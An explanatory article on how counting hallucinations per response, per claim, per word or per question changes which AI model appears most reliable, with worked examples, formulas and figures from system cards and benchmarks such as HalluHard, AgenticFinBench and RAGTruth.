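# How the unit of counting changes which AI model appears to hallucinate least

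## What is counted when an AI model's hallucinations are measured?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Examples include a made-up court case, or a sales figure that does not appear in the report the model was asked to summarise. Developers and outside testers measure how often models hallucinate by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed way of marking the replies. The result is usually a percentage, called the hallucination rate.

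Testers calculate hallucination rates in different ways. Some divide the number of replies that contain a mistake by the number of all replies. Others divide false statements by all statements, or wrong answers by all questions. Two figures called "hallucination rate" can therefore measure different things, and the difference can be large enough to change which model looks best.

### False about the world, or missing from the source

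Researchers commonly sort hallucinations into two kinds. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a *factuality hallucination* as text that conflicts with what is known about the world, and a *faithfulness hallucination* as text that conflicts with or goes beyond the prompt or the documents a search tool has fetched. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the faithfulness kind with a model's summary stating that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article states that the agency approved it in 2019.

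That summary fails both tests, since the agency did approve the vaccine. But a summary can pass one test and fail the other. If the summary added that Merck makes the vaccine, and the article never mentioned Merck, the addition would be true but unfaithful. If the article misprinted the year as 2009 and the summary repeated it, the summary would be faithful but false. Whoever marks the answer has to decide in advance which test to apply.

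*HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, defines both kinds together as output that "appears credible but is factually incorrect or not faithful" to its context, then divides them into 11 finer categories. Other papers use different labels for similar categories. *Intrinsic* hallucination, for instance, largely overlaps with the faithfulness kind. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* takes such overlaps as a sign that the field has not yet settled its categories.

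*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, defines hallucination solely as a lack of grounding, meaning that neither the documents in the prompt nor the knowledge the model picked up in training supports the output. Because people outside the developer can't easily inspect the training data, the researchers tell the model to cite a source for each factual claim. Except on the programming questions, they then check whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, so a true statement with a made-up reference is scored as an error.

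Fan and colleagues check the content of a claim as well as its reference. In their example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and it cited the right paper. But according to that paper, the benchmark's answers should not change over time. A marker who checked only that the paper exists would have passed the claim. Fan and colleagues also exclude some falsehoods, such as "1+1=3", which they treat as faulty reasoning rather than hallucination. A tester who counted every false statement would include it.

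### Three choices behind every rate

Anyone who computes a hallucination rate has to settle what counts as an error, what to divide the errors by, and what silence costs.

What counts as an error can depend on its severity as well as its kind. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes a chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, that shows both the percentage of incorrect claims and the percentage of responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim. A minor error raises the first figure but not the second.

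The denominator is the unit of counting, and five units are in common use:

- A *response* is one complete answer to one prompt. The *per-response error rate* is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim.
- A *claim* is one checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. The *per-claim error rate* is the number of false claims divided by the number of all claims made.
- An *object* is a thing that a model reports seeing in an image.
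- A *word* or *token* is a unit of length. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, often a whole word or part of one.) Errors per 100 words or tokens give an *error density*.
- A *question*, in a short-answer test, is an item with one known answer.

A model can leave information out in two ways. *Abstention* means declining to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know". An *omission* is a fact that a good answer would contain but the model's answer does not.

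### One answer, marked five ways

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph and asks what is in it and when the tower opened. The photograph shows the Eiffel Tower, some trees, and a man asleep on a bench. The model replies:

> The photo shows the Eiffel Tower with trees and a bicycle in front of it. The tower stands in Paris and it opened in 1899.

The reply describes a bicycle that isn't in the photograph and says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when it opened in 1889. The bicycle is a failure of faithfulness, because the description should be based on the photograph. The date is a failure of factuality. A marker might split the reply into five claims: the photo shows the Eiffel Tower, trees stand in front of it, a bicycle stands in front of it, the tower is in Paris, and it opened in 1899. Someone who split the text differently would get a different total. The reply is 25 words long.

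| Unit | What the marker looks at | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Does the reply contain any false claim? | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Claim | Each of the five statements | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Object | Tower, trees, bicycle | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Word | Errors against length | 2 in 25 words | 8 per 100 words |
| Question | The opening date only | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All five results are correct, but they respond differently when the answer changes. If the answer gave the right date but still included the bicycle, the per-claim error rate would halve to 20%, the error density would halve to 4 per 100 words, and the question would count as right. The object figure would stay at 33%, because the date is not an object, and the per-response figure would stay at 100%, because one false claim is enough to fail the reply.

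When the user asked what was in the picture, the model left out the man on the bench. None of the five counts includes this omission.

A single benchmark can use more than one unit of counting. For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and verify. Programming answers rarely include citations, so they judge each of those responses as a whole, checking for errors such as a command to install software that does not exist or a call to a nonexistent function. Their headline average covers all four subjects, so it mixes a per-claim rate with judgments of whole responses.

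### Averaging over responses or pooling the claims

A tester who counts claims can still combine many responses into one figure in two ways. *Pooling* divides the total number of false claims across all responses by the total number of claims. *Averaging* calculates the share of claims that are false in each response, then takes the mean of those shares.

The tower answer has 2 false claims out of 5. If a longer answer has 1 false claim out of 20, pooling the claims from both answers gives 3 false claims out of 25, or 12%. Averaging the two answers' rates, 40% and 5%, gives 22.5% for the same text.

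In symbols, let response $i$ contain $n_i$ claims, of which $f_i$ are false, and let there be $N$ responses:

$$\text{pooled}=\frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i n_i}\qquad\qquad \text{averaged}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

The pooled rate gives a response with 20 claims four times the weight of a response with 5, while the averaged rate weights them equally. If response $i$ has error rate $r_i=f_i/n_i$, the pooled rate minus the averaged rate equals the covariance of $n_i$ and $r_i$, divided by the mean of $n_i$. The two rates agree when the number of claims and the error rate are uncorrelated. Pooling gives the lower figure when responses with fewer claims tend to have higher error rates, as here, and the higher figure when responses with more claims do.

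Refusals complicate the measurement further. If the model declines to answer in a third response, that response contains no claims, so the pooled rate stays at 12%. The refusal's own error rate is zero divided by zero, so the tester has to decide how to count it. Leaving it out keeps the average at 22.5%, while counting it as 0% lowers the average to 15%. The per-response error rate falls from 100% to 67%, because two of the three responses contain an error. A reader told only that "15% of claims were false" cannot tell which of these conventions produced the figure.

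### Correct, wrong or abstained

Short-answer tests grade each reply as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. Each question has one accepted answer, and each reply is counted as correct, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results this way, as accuracy, error and abstention rates that add up to 100%.

The same three outcomes can produce several hallucination rates. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all questions, about 29% of the 70 it attempted, and 40% of the 50 it did not answer correctly.

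The last of these is close to the definition behind a prominent current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which tests factual recall across subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The company divides incorrect answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and answers graded as partial. The result measures how often a model that lacked the right answer gave a wrong one when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. Reading the figure as "the share of answers that are wrong" would be badly misleading, since for the imaginary model it is twice the share of all questions answered wrongly.

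How an abstention counts also depends on the score. Under plain accuracy, abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, so the imaginary model gets 50 whether its other 50 replies are abstentions or wrong answers. OpenAI objects to ranking models this way because it considers errors worse than abstentions. A *net score* subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a net score for the public questions of the same benchmark, with abstentions counted as zero. The imaginary model would get 50 minus 20, or 30 on a scale from −100 to 100. If it had guessed wrongly on all 30 questions it skipped, it would have scored zero.

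In longer answers, a model often leaves something out without clearly abstaining. To identify the omission, a grader needs a list of what a good answer would have contained, or at least a judgement about it. Testers who want to capture omissions have to measure them separately. The GPT-5 chart has a third set of bars for the number of correct claims per response, which at least shows how much a reply delivered. Anthropic scores "important omissions" (failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important) separately from "input hallucination" (misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages). Both scores come from an automated audit that rates behaviour on a scale with a maximum of 10 and averages the ratings over roughly 4,100 test investigations per model. They measure frequency or severity, so they are not comparable with a percentage of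 false claims.

### Why people read these figures as safety figures

Developers publish many of these numbers in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it for risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a "Safety Overview" and places its chapter on hallucinations between those on health and alignment, which covers whether the model respects the limits and intentions of the people it works for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update published on the company's Deployment Safety Hub, keeps that order. Anthropic puts its factual-question results inside the alignment assessment itself, under "Honesty and hallucinations". A reader who sees a hallucination rate a few pages from tests of cyberattack capability will naturally take a lower number to mean a safer model.

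One reasonable argument for the placement is that people act on what a model tells them about a drug or a legal deadline, and Fan and colleagues point out that users find errors on such matters hard to detect. But most of the rates described above give every error the same weight, so a wrong dose and a wrong opening date for a tower each count as one error.

The sample of prompts matters for the same reason. For the Astra card, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. It warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations prone to hallucination.

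The most useful unit for safety depends on what the reader will do with the answer. Someone who forwards a model's whole memo to a client wants to know how likely the memo is to contain a mistake, and the per-response error rate comes closest to measuring that. The per-claim error rate is more useful to someone who looks up one date in the memo and ignores the rest.

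## How can the same answers make different models look safest?

Suppose a tester puts the same questions to three imaginary models and checks every claim in the replies. Each model's answers are all the same length, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

- Model A makes 5 claims in 60 words, and 4% of its claims are false.
- Model B makes 30 claims in 750 words, and 2% of its claims are false.
- Model C makes the same claims as A, errors included, but takes 400 words over them.

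B has the lowest error rate per claim. But it makes six times as many claims as A, so it produces more false ones, an average of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 per response, against 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 for A and C. Dividing errors by length changes the order again. A makes 0.33 errors per 100 words, B makes 0.08 and C makes 0.05. C has the lowest rate per word because it uses 340 more words than A to make the same five claims.

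The per-response error rate takes one more step. Let $p$ be the per-claim error rate and $n$ the number of claims in a response. If errors are independent, meaning that one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all $n$ claims are true is $(1-p)^n$. The per-response error rate $R$ is the chance that at least one is false:

$$R = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For A and C this gives 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. For B it gives 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45.5%. (Statisticians use the same formula for the chance of at least one false alarm in a batch of tests.)

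Suppose a full answer would contain 40 facts, and each true claim supplies one of them. A and C supply 4.8 facts on average and leave out 35.2. B supplies 29.4 and leaves out 10.6.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best | Reader's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-claim error rate | 4% | 2% | 4% | B | Can I trust the one fact I looked up? |
| Per-response error rate | 18.5% | 45.5% | 18.5% | A and C | Can I pass this answer on unchecked? |
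| False claims per response | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A and C | How many corrections will it need? |
| False claims per 100 words | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.05 | C | How often will I meet an error as I read? |
| Facts left out, of 40 | 35.2 | 10.6 | 35.2 | B | How much will I fail to learn? |

The second and third measures are easy to confuse. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a set of slides on quality control, makes the same distinction between the fraction of faulty units and the mean number of faults per unit, and notes that only the mean can exceed 1. If B wrote 60 claims per response at the same 2% rate, it would average 1.2 false claims per response, but only 70% of its responses would contain at least one.

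### Longer answers have more chances to go wrong

A's per-response rate is low largely because its responses contain so few claims. A reader who needs 30 claims' worth of information would have to ask A six questions. If A's per-claim rate stays at 4%, the chance of at least one false claim among the 30 is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or 71%. A single response from B also contains 30 claims, and the chance that at least one is false is 45.5%.

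Travel safety rankings also depend on the unit of counting. In British figures for the 1990s, flying killed about three times as many people per journey as driving, but only about a sixtieth as many per kilometre. Flights are longer than drives, much as B's responses contain more facts.

The effect of length shows up in real answers too. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them search and use tools, on 230 financial questions. It sorted the answers from one agent, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. In the group with the fewest claims, 43% of answers contained at least one claim that the automated checker refuted or could not verify. In the group with the most, 81% did. Yet the share of individual claims with this problem stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% across the groups.

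A model's per-claim rate can also change with the length of its answer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of false claims rose from 5.5% at about 100 words to 9.5% at about 500. Their experiments suggest that the model uses up the facts it knows well and moves on to facts it knows less well, which they call facts exhaustion. *AgenticFinBench* shows no such rise for Kimi K3, which could look facts up. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) also reports no systematic rise in hallucinations towards the end of answers, though it had too few long answers for firm results on them.

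If facts exhaustion applies to A, its rate would rise above 4% once it had to make 30 claims. Comparing A's 4% with B's 2% would then understate B's advantage, because A stopped before it reached the harder facts.

### What a missing fact has to cost

To charge for omissions as well as errors, let a false claim cost 1 point and a missing fact cost $c$ points. The average cost of a response is then:

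$$\text{A: } 0.2+35.2c \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.6+10.6c$$

If omissions are free, A wins by 0.2 to 0.6. As $c$ rises, A's total grows faster because A leaves out 24.6 more facts. The two totals are equal when $24.6c = 0.4$, so the break-even cost is:

$$c^{*}=\frac{0.6-0.2}{35.2-10.6}\approx 0.016$$

B overtakes A once an omission counts for more than about 1.6% of a false claim. A reader would prefer A only if they would rather miss 61 facts than be told one false thing. Some readers might hold that demanding standard if the false thing could get them killed or barred from their profession.

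The length of the full list doesn't affect the break-even, because a longer list adds the same number of omissions to both models (60 each for a list of 100 facts). The break-even does depend on whether B's extra claims are worth having. If only half of B's true claims appeared on the list, B would supply 14.7 of the listed facts, and the break-even would rise to 0.4 ÷ 9.9, or about 4%.

In general, let $m$ be the average number of false claims per response and $t$ the average number of wanted facts supplied. When B makes more false claims but also supplies more facts, it wins for any omission cost above:

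$$c^{*}=\frac{m_B-m_A}{t_B-t_A}$$

Some published scores give an omission a weight far above 1.6%. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes GAMUT, a benchmark that checks each answer against a list of required content. A correct item earns 1, a missing item 0 and a contradicted item a negative score, with partial credit for imprecise answers. If a contradiction scored −1, every false claim contradicted a listed fact, and all 40 facts had equal weight, A would score (4.8 − 0.2) ÷ 40, or 0.12, and B would score (29.4 − 0.6) ÷ 40, or 0.72.

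Equal weights favor B, because a sensible short answer gives the most important facts first. GAMUT accounts for this by assigning 60% of the score to content critical to the answer. If exactly five facts were critical and A's five claims addressed them, A would score about 0.55. B would still score higher, about 0.85, if it covered those five and spread its other claims evenly over the rest of the list.

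False claims also differ in importance. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of clinical notes written by language models, in which 44% of hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or management and the rest presumably could not. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave feedback on AI summaries of patients' records reported missing information more often than hallucinations. But one of the hallucinations changed a patient's heart-valve disease from "moderate" to "severe", which could have led to the wrong treatment. A tester who can weight each error and omission by its harm can use the summed weights in the break-even formula instead of the plain counts, though it is hard to get people to agree on the weights.

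### When errors cluster

B's per-response rate of 45.5% depends on the assumption that its errors are independent. If all its false claims instead fell in a tenth of its responses, its per-response rate would be 10%, well below A's 18.5%. B would still average 0.6 false claims per response, with 6 in each bad response, and its per-claim rate and error density would stay the same.

A simple relation holds whether or not errors are independent. If $s$ is the average number of false claims in the responses that contain any, then:

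$$R=\frac{m}{s}$$

If errors are independent, B's bad responses contain an average of 1.32 false claims each. B averages 0.6 false claims per response overall, so its per-response rate is 0.6 ÷ 1.32, or 45.5%. B ties with A if its bad responses average about 3.25 false claims. B's per-response rate would be 60% if no response contained more than one false claim, and 2% if every claim in its bad responses were false. The 2% claim-level rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of B's answers are clean.

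Computer chip makers faced a similar problem decades ago. *Modification of Control Charts for Use in an Integrated Circuit Fabrication Environment* (1989) states that the usual statistical model, which assumes defects occur independently, is known to be false for chips. It proposes quality-control charts that allow for clustered defects.

A language model's errors cluster partly because some questions are harder than others. Suppose B made no errors on half the questions and had a 4% per-claim error rate on the other half. Its overall per-claim rate would still be 2%, but only 35% of its responses would contain an error. When answers have a fixed length, any variation in difficulty between questions makes the per-response rate lower than the independence formula predicts.

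Variation *within* a response has the opposite effect, raising the share of responses that contain an error. If 25 of B's 30 claims were certain to be true and the other 5 each had an independent 12% chance of being false, the average would again be 2%, but 47% of responses would contain an error. The same effect matters for a well-known argument about long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 37% of 100-token outputs will be entirely correct, and longer ones will do worse. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects this argument for wrongly treating all tokens alike. But at the same average error rate, uneven risk within an output makes a fully correct output slightly less likely. The objection therefore works only if the average error rate is well below 1% or if later text repairs earlier mistakes, and the paper says such repairs are routine.

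Real errors do cluster. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, counted the unsupported claims in each answer from systems that search a body of law before replying. A system built on GPT-4 made 63 unsupported claims in 149 answers about European data protection law, and one built on GPT-5 made 71 in 168 answers about a national civil code. Both averaged 0.42 per answer. But 30.9% of the GPT-4 system's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 22.0% of the GPT-5 system's, whose errors were concentrated in fewer answers (one had nine). Because the two systems answered different questions, these results show the effect of clustering but not which model is better.

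The independence formula also overestimates how many responses contain errors on the financial questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, made 126.8 claims per response, of which 0.62% were hallucinated. The formula predicts errors in about 55% of responses, but Zhou and colleagues found them in 41.7%. Another agent, DuMate, made 38.7 claims per response, of which 2.38% were hallucinated. The formula predicts errors in 61% of its responses, but the measured rate was also 41.7%. Much of the gap is probably due to hallucinations clustering in the same responses. Some may come from using each agent's average number of claims, which makes the formula overstate the per-response rate when answers vary in length.

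Zhou and colleagues also report that the worst tenth of questions held between 38% and 93% of each agent's unconfirmed claims, meaning those the checker refuted or could not verify. The 93% figure is for GPT-6 Luna, and since only 11.7% of its responses contained an unconfirmed claim, the worst tenth was bound to hold nearly all of those claims. DuMate's 38% is a sign of real concentration, because 90% of its responses contained an unconfirmed claim.

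Errors might also cluster because one mistake leads to another. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 fairly small models prompts that each combined five questions on one topic. Accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right ones. They interpreted this as errors compounding. But half of their topics came from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, so three wrong answers in a row may just mean that the model knows little about the topic.

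Zhao and colleagues tested the compounding explanation more directly. They put a false statement into the opening sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and had the model write the rest. The later sentences were about as accurate as before, with 91.2% of claims supported compared with 90.8%. They also found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between errors in neighbouring claims. That correlation doesn't measure how much errors cluster overall, because the calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography. This removes any differences between biographies, such as more errors about obscure people than famous ones. For GPT-4o at least, hard topics look like a better explanation than compounding mistakes.

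### When a change of unit can reverse the ranking

Each of the four error measures in the table divides the number of false claims per response, $m$, by something different. B makes 3 times as many false claims as A, but it also makes 6 times as many claims and writes 12.5 times as many words, so its error rate is lower than A's per claim and per word. The per-response rate is $m$ divided by $s$, the average number of false claims in responses that contain any. With independent errors, B's $s$ is only 1.2 times A's, so B does worse than A on this measure.

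The general rule follows from these ratios. B has the lower rate whenever its errors, as a multiple of A's, are fewer than its denominator as a multiple of A's. If $d$ and $D$ are the denominators for two units, the units rank A and B in opposite orders exactly when the ratio of errors lies between the two ratios of denominators:

$$\frac{d_B}{d_A}<\frac{m_B}{m_A}<\frac{D_B}{D_A}$$

The same test explains why C has a lower error density than B. B makes 3 times as many false claims as C in only 1.9 times as many words.

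With independent errors and fixed lengths, the condition for a reversal between claims and responses becomes a range of per-claim rates. B does better than A by claim but worse by response if its per-claim rate satisfies:

$$1-(1-p_A)^{n_A/n_B}<p_B<p_A$$

When B makes 30 claims to A's 5, the ranking reverses if B's error rate is between 0.68% and 4%, and B's 2% is well inside that range. If B made only 6 claims, the range would shrink to between 3.3% and 4%, and at 5 claims there would be no range at all. Large differences in length therefore make reversals easy. Zhou and colleagues note that the two counts can rank real agents differently.

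The ranking of two models cannot reverse if they make the same number of claims in the same number of words and their errors cluster to the same degree. The model with fewer false claims then does better on every error measure, and it also omits fewer wanted facts if every true claim supplies one. The two versions of B showed that equal length does not rule out a reversal if errors cluster differently.

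A reversal is also impossible when one model makes fewer false claims and has fewer responses containing them, while making at least as many claims, writing at least as many words and leaving out no more facts. B would meet these conditions if its per-claim error rate fell to 0.5%. If errors were independent, it would then average 0.15 false claims per response, have an error in 14% of responses and make 0.02 errors per 100 words, beating A and C on every row of the table.

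## Do real models change places when errors are counted by claim, response or word?

Models sometimes change places when the unit of counting changes, though less often than is mathematically possible. In most published comparisons, the same model leads whether errors are counted by claim, response or word, and only the size of its lead changes. Changes in rank mostly occur between models that were nearly tied by one measure or that produce very different amounts of text.

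### OpenAI's figures for claims and responses

The cleanest test is for one developer to score the same models by claim and by response on the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does this for four models, using prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Both the models and the grader could browse the web. The grader, another language model, picked out the claims in each reply and looked for major and minor errors.

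| Model | False claims | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response | False claims per response (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The last column can be calculated from OpenAI's other figures if the company pooled each model's claims across responses and marked each claim either right or wrong. On that assumption, o3's 7.7 correct claims per response are 87.3% of its total, so it made about 8.8 claims per response, of which about 1.1 were false.

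Among the four models, one of the six pairs changes order. o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o by claim and slightly worse by response. o3 makes about 13% more claims than GPT-4o, so it produces about 11% more false ones despite its lower error rate.

The ranking reverses here, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. The two models are 0.2 percentage points apart by claim, OpenAI gives no error margins for the comparison, and its grader's verdicts matched those of human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more errors than the humans did. It is safer to call the models tied by claim, with o3 a little behind by response.

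OpenAI compares each new model with its predecessor. Its *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, gives the improvement over GPT-5.2 both by claim and by response, on prompts where users had flagged a factual error. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were false and 5.8% of its responses had a major error, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1.

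| New model and predecessor | Fall in share of claims that are false | Fall in share of responses with an error | Errors that count against a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, o3 | 65% | 78% | Major only |
| gpt-5-main, GPT-4o | 26% | 44% | Major only |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | about 47% | about 34% | Major only |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | Any |

The newer model does better by both claim and response in every row, so no row shows a reversal. But the response figure improves more than the claim figure in the first two rows and less in the last two.

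The formula for independent errors predicts the second pattern. A response with three false claims still counts as bad after a newer model gets two of them right, so the share of bad responses should fall more slowly than the share of false claims when response length stays the same.

The GPT-5 figures break this rule partly because minor errors count only towards the claim rate, and partly because the number of claims per response differs. The share of claims that were false was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. It also made fewer claims per response (about 7.5 against 8.8), so its false claims per response were 70% lower. The share of responses with a major error was 78% lower, so either fewer of the remaining errors were major or the major ones fell in fewer responses. For gpt-5-main, the three reductions are 26%, 38% and 44%.

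So some of the per-response gain came from saying less, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how bad a missing fact is compared with a false claim. gpt-5-main gives 0.9 fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o and 0.38 fewer false ones. If the user wanted every correct claim, GPT-4o is better when a missing fact is more than about 42% as bad as a false claim. The case for gpt-5-thinking over o3 is much stronger. It gives 0.5 fewer correct claims per response and 0.78 fewer false ones, so o3 would suit only a reader who minds one missing fact more than one and a half false claims.

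GPT-5.4's claims are 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses are only 18% less likely to contain an error. This difference has at least two possible explanations, and OpenAI publishes too little to choose between them. The first is that both models make the same number of claims, errors are independent, and GPT-5.2 averages about 1.5 false claims per response. About 79% of GPT-5.2's responses would then contain an error, compared with about 65% of GPT-5.4's. Rates that high may be plausible for prompts chosen because an earlier model got them wrong. The second is that errors are rare enough that few responses contain two, and GPT-5.4 makes about 22% more claims per response (0.82 ÷ 0.67).

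The first explanation can account for little in GPT-5.2's case, because major errors appear in under 9% of its responses. Its answers probably contain more claims than GPT-5.1's, or a larger share of its errors are major.

Percentages from different announcements can't be compared directly. The August 2025 system card reports errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 4.8% of its responses. In the GPT-5.2 comparison, Aigazine gives GPT-5 Thinking error rates of 1.1% by claim and 7.3% by response. The second claim rate is about a quarter of the first, while the response rate is about 50% higher. These differences more likely come from changes in the prompts, the grader or the way it extracts claims than from changes in the model.

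Differences in wording also make these figures hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *GPT 5.5*, describes the new model's individual claims as 23% more likely to be factually correct. That differs from "33% less likely to be false". If 10% of a model's claims are false, cutting that by a third raises the share that are correct from 90% to 93.3%, so a claim is only 3.7% more likely to be correct. A literal 23% rise is possible only if at most 81% of the older model's claims were correct.

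Mowshowitz also points out that testing on conversations where an earlier model failed should give any newer model a small edge, and that GPT-5.5 makes many more claims, which raises the chance of at least one being false. The first point applies equally to GPT-5.4. It also applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations. The hallucination chapter of the Astra card gives no per-claim rate, so readers can't use it to check whether the two units agree.

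The same card does show answer length reversing a ranking, though in a health test rather than a hallucination rate. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers averaged 2,285 characters and Astra's 1,760, so the adjustment lowered Terra's score from 58.7 to 57.0 and raised Astra's from 56.9 to 58.3. Astra moved from third place to first, which Terra had held before the adjustment.

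### More answers, right and wrong

PersonQA is an OpenAI test of questions about public figures. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3's tendency to make more claims overall, including more accurate ones and more false ones.

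The explanation accounts for only part of o3's higher error rate. If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%. About 36% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's. Dividing by attempts therefore shrinks o1's advantage from a factor of two to a factor of 1.4, though some of o3's extra attempts were presumably on harder questions that o1 skipped. o3 comes first only when correct answers earn credit, and AA-Omniscience and other short-answer tests need a rule for how much credit correct answers earn against wrong ones.

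### Counting by word

Published comparisons by length are scarcer. In an older example from law, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial research tools that search legal documents before answering, and graded whole answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated in about 33% of its answers, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in about 17% each. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ and 175 for Practical Law.

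Dividing the share of bad answers by length gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Per 100 words, Westlaw has 0.094 bad answers, Practical Law 0.097 and Lexis+ 0.078. Westlaw is therefore about level with Practical Law by this measure, although it is twice as bad as either rival when counted by response. The calculation counts each bad answer once, however many errors it contains, so it can't show which of the two has more errors per word. It does suggest that answer length accounts for much of the gap between Westlaw and its rivals.

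Practical Law's 17% hallucination rate also changes when incomplete answers are excluded. More than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning the tool declined to answer or didn't properly support its answer. At least two in five of the rest contained a hallucination, about the same share as Westlaw's and about twice that of Lexis+.

Measuring error density properly requires someone to mark where each error occurs in the text. Niu and colleagues (2024) did this for *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. Annotators highlighted the exact words that the documents contradicted or failed to support, so the researchers could count both affected responses and highlighted passages per 100 words. OpenAI's two models did better than the four open ones on both measures. The models were so far apart that changing the unit was unlikely to alter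 their order.

Researchers can turn highlights like these into *token-level labels*, which mark every token as hallucinated or not. These labels are useful for training a detector that underlines doubtful words while a person reads, and for showing an editor what to delete. A per-response label shows only that something in the reply is wrong.

Token-level labels are less suitable for ranking models, because the share of bad tokens depends on how much text an error takes up. In the 25-word answer about the Eiffel Tower, an annotator who highlights only "bicycle" and "1899" marks 8% of the words, while one who highlights "a bicycle" and "it opened in 1899" marks 24% for the same errors. A harmless invented anecdote might take up fifty tokens, while a wrong digit in a drug dose takes up one. *RAGTruth* mostly avoids this problem by counting highlighted passages, each of which counts once regardless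 of its length.

### What sampling five claims does

HalluHard, the benchmark of cited answers on law, research, medicine and programming, handles length differently. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, 250 for each of the first three subjects and 200 for programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three replies. To save money, the researchers use only 100 conversations for each of the first three subjects and check five randomly chosen claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they judge each of the 600 replies as a whole, because a function that looks nonexistent on its own may be defined elsewhere in the reply.

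They argue, only partly correctly, that the fixed sample prevents a model from improving its score by making fewer, less informative claims. Sampling stops a reply with 30 claims from outweighing one with 5, which makes the result close to an averaged rate instead of a pooled one. But it can't account for the claims that a cautious model never made.

Suppose a model's first five claims each have a 0.5% chance of being false and the next 25 each have a 2.3% chance. Five claims drawn at random from all 30 would have an average error rate of 2%. If the model had stopped after the first five, the rate would have been 0.5%. Drawing the same number of claims from each answer therefore still favors the shorter answer, because it leaves out the claims that are more likely to be false.

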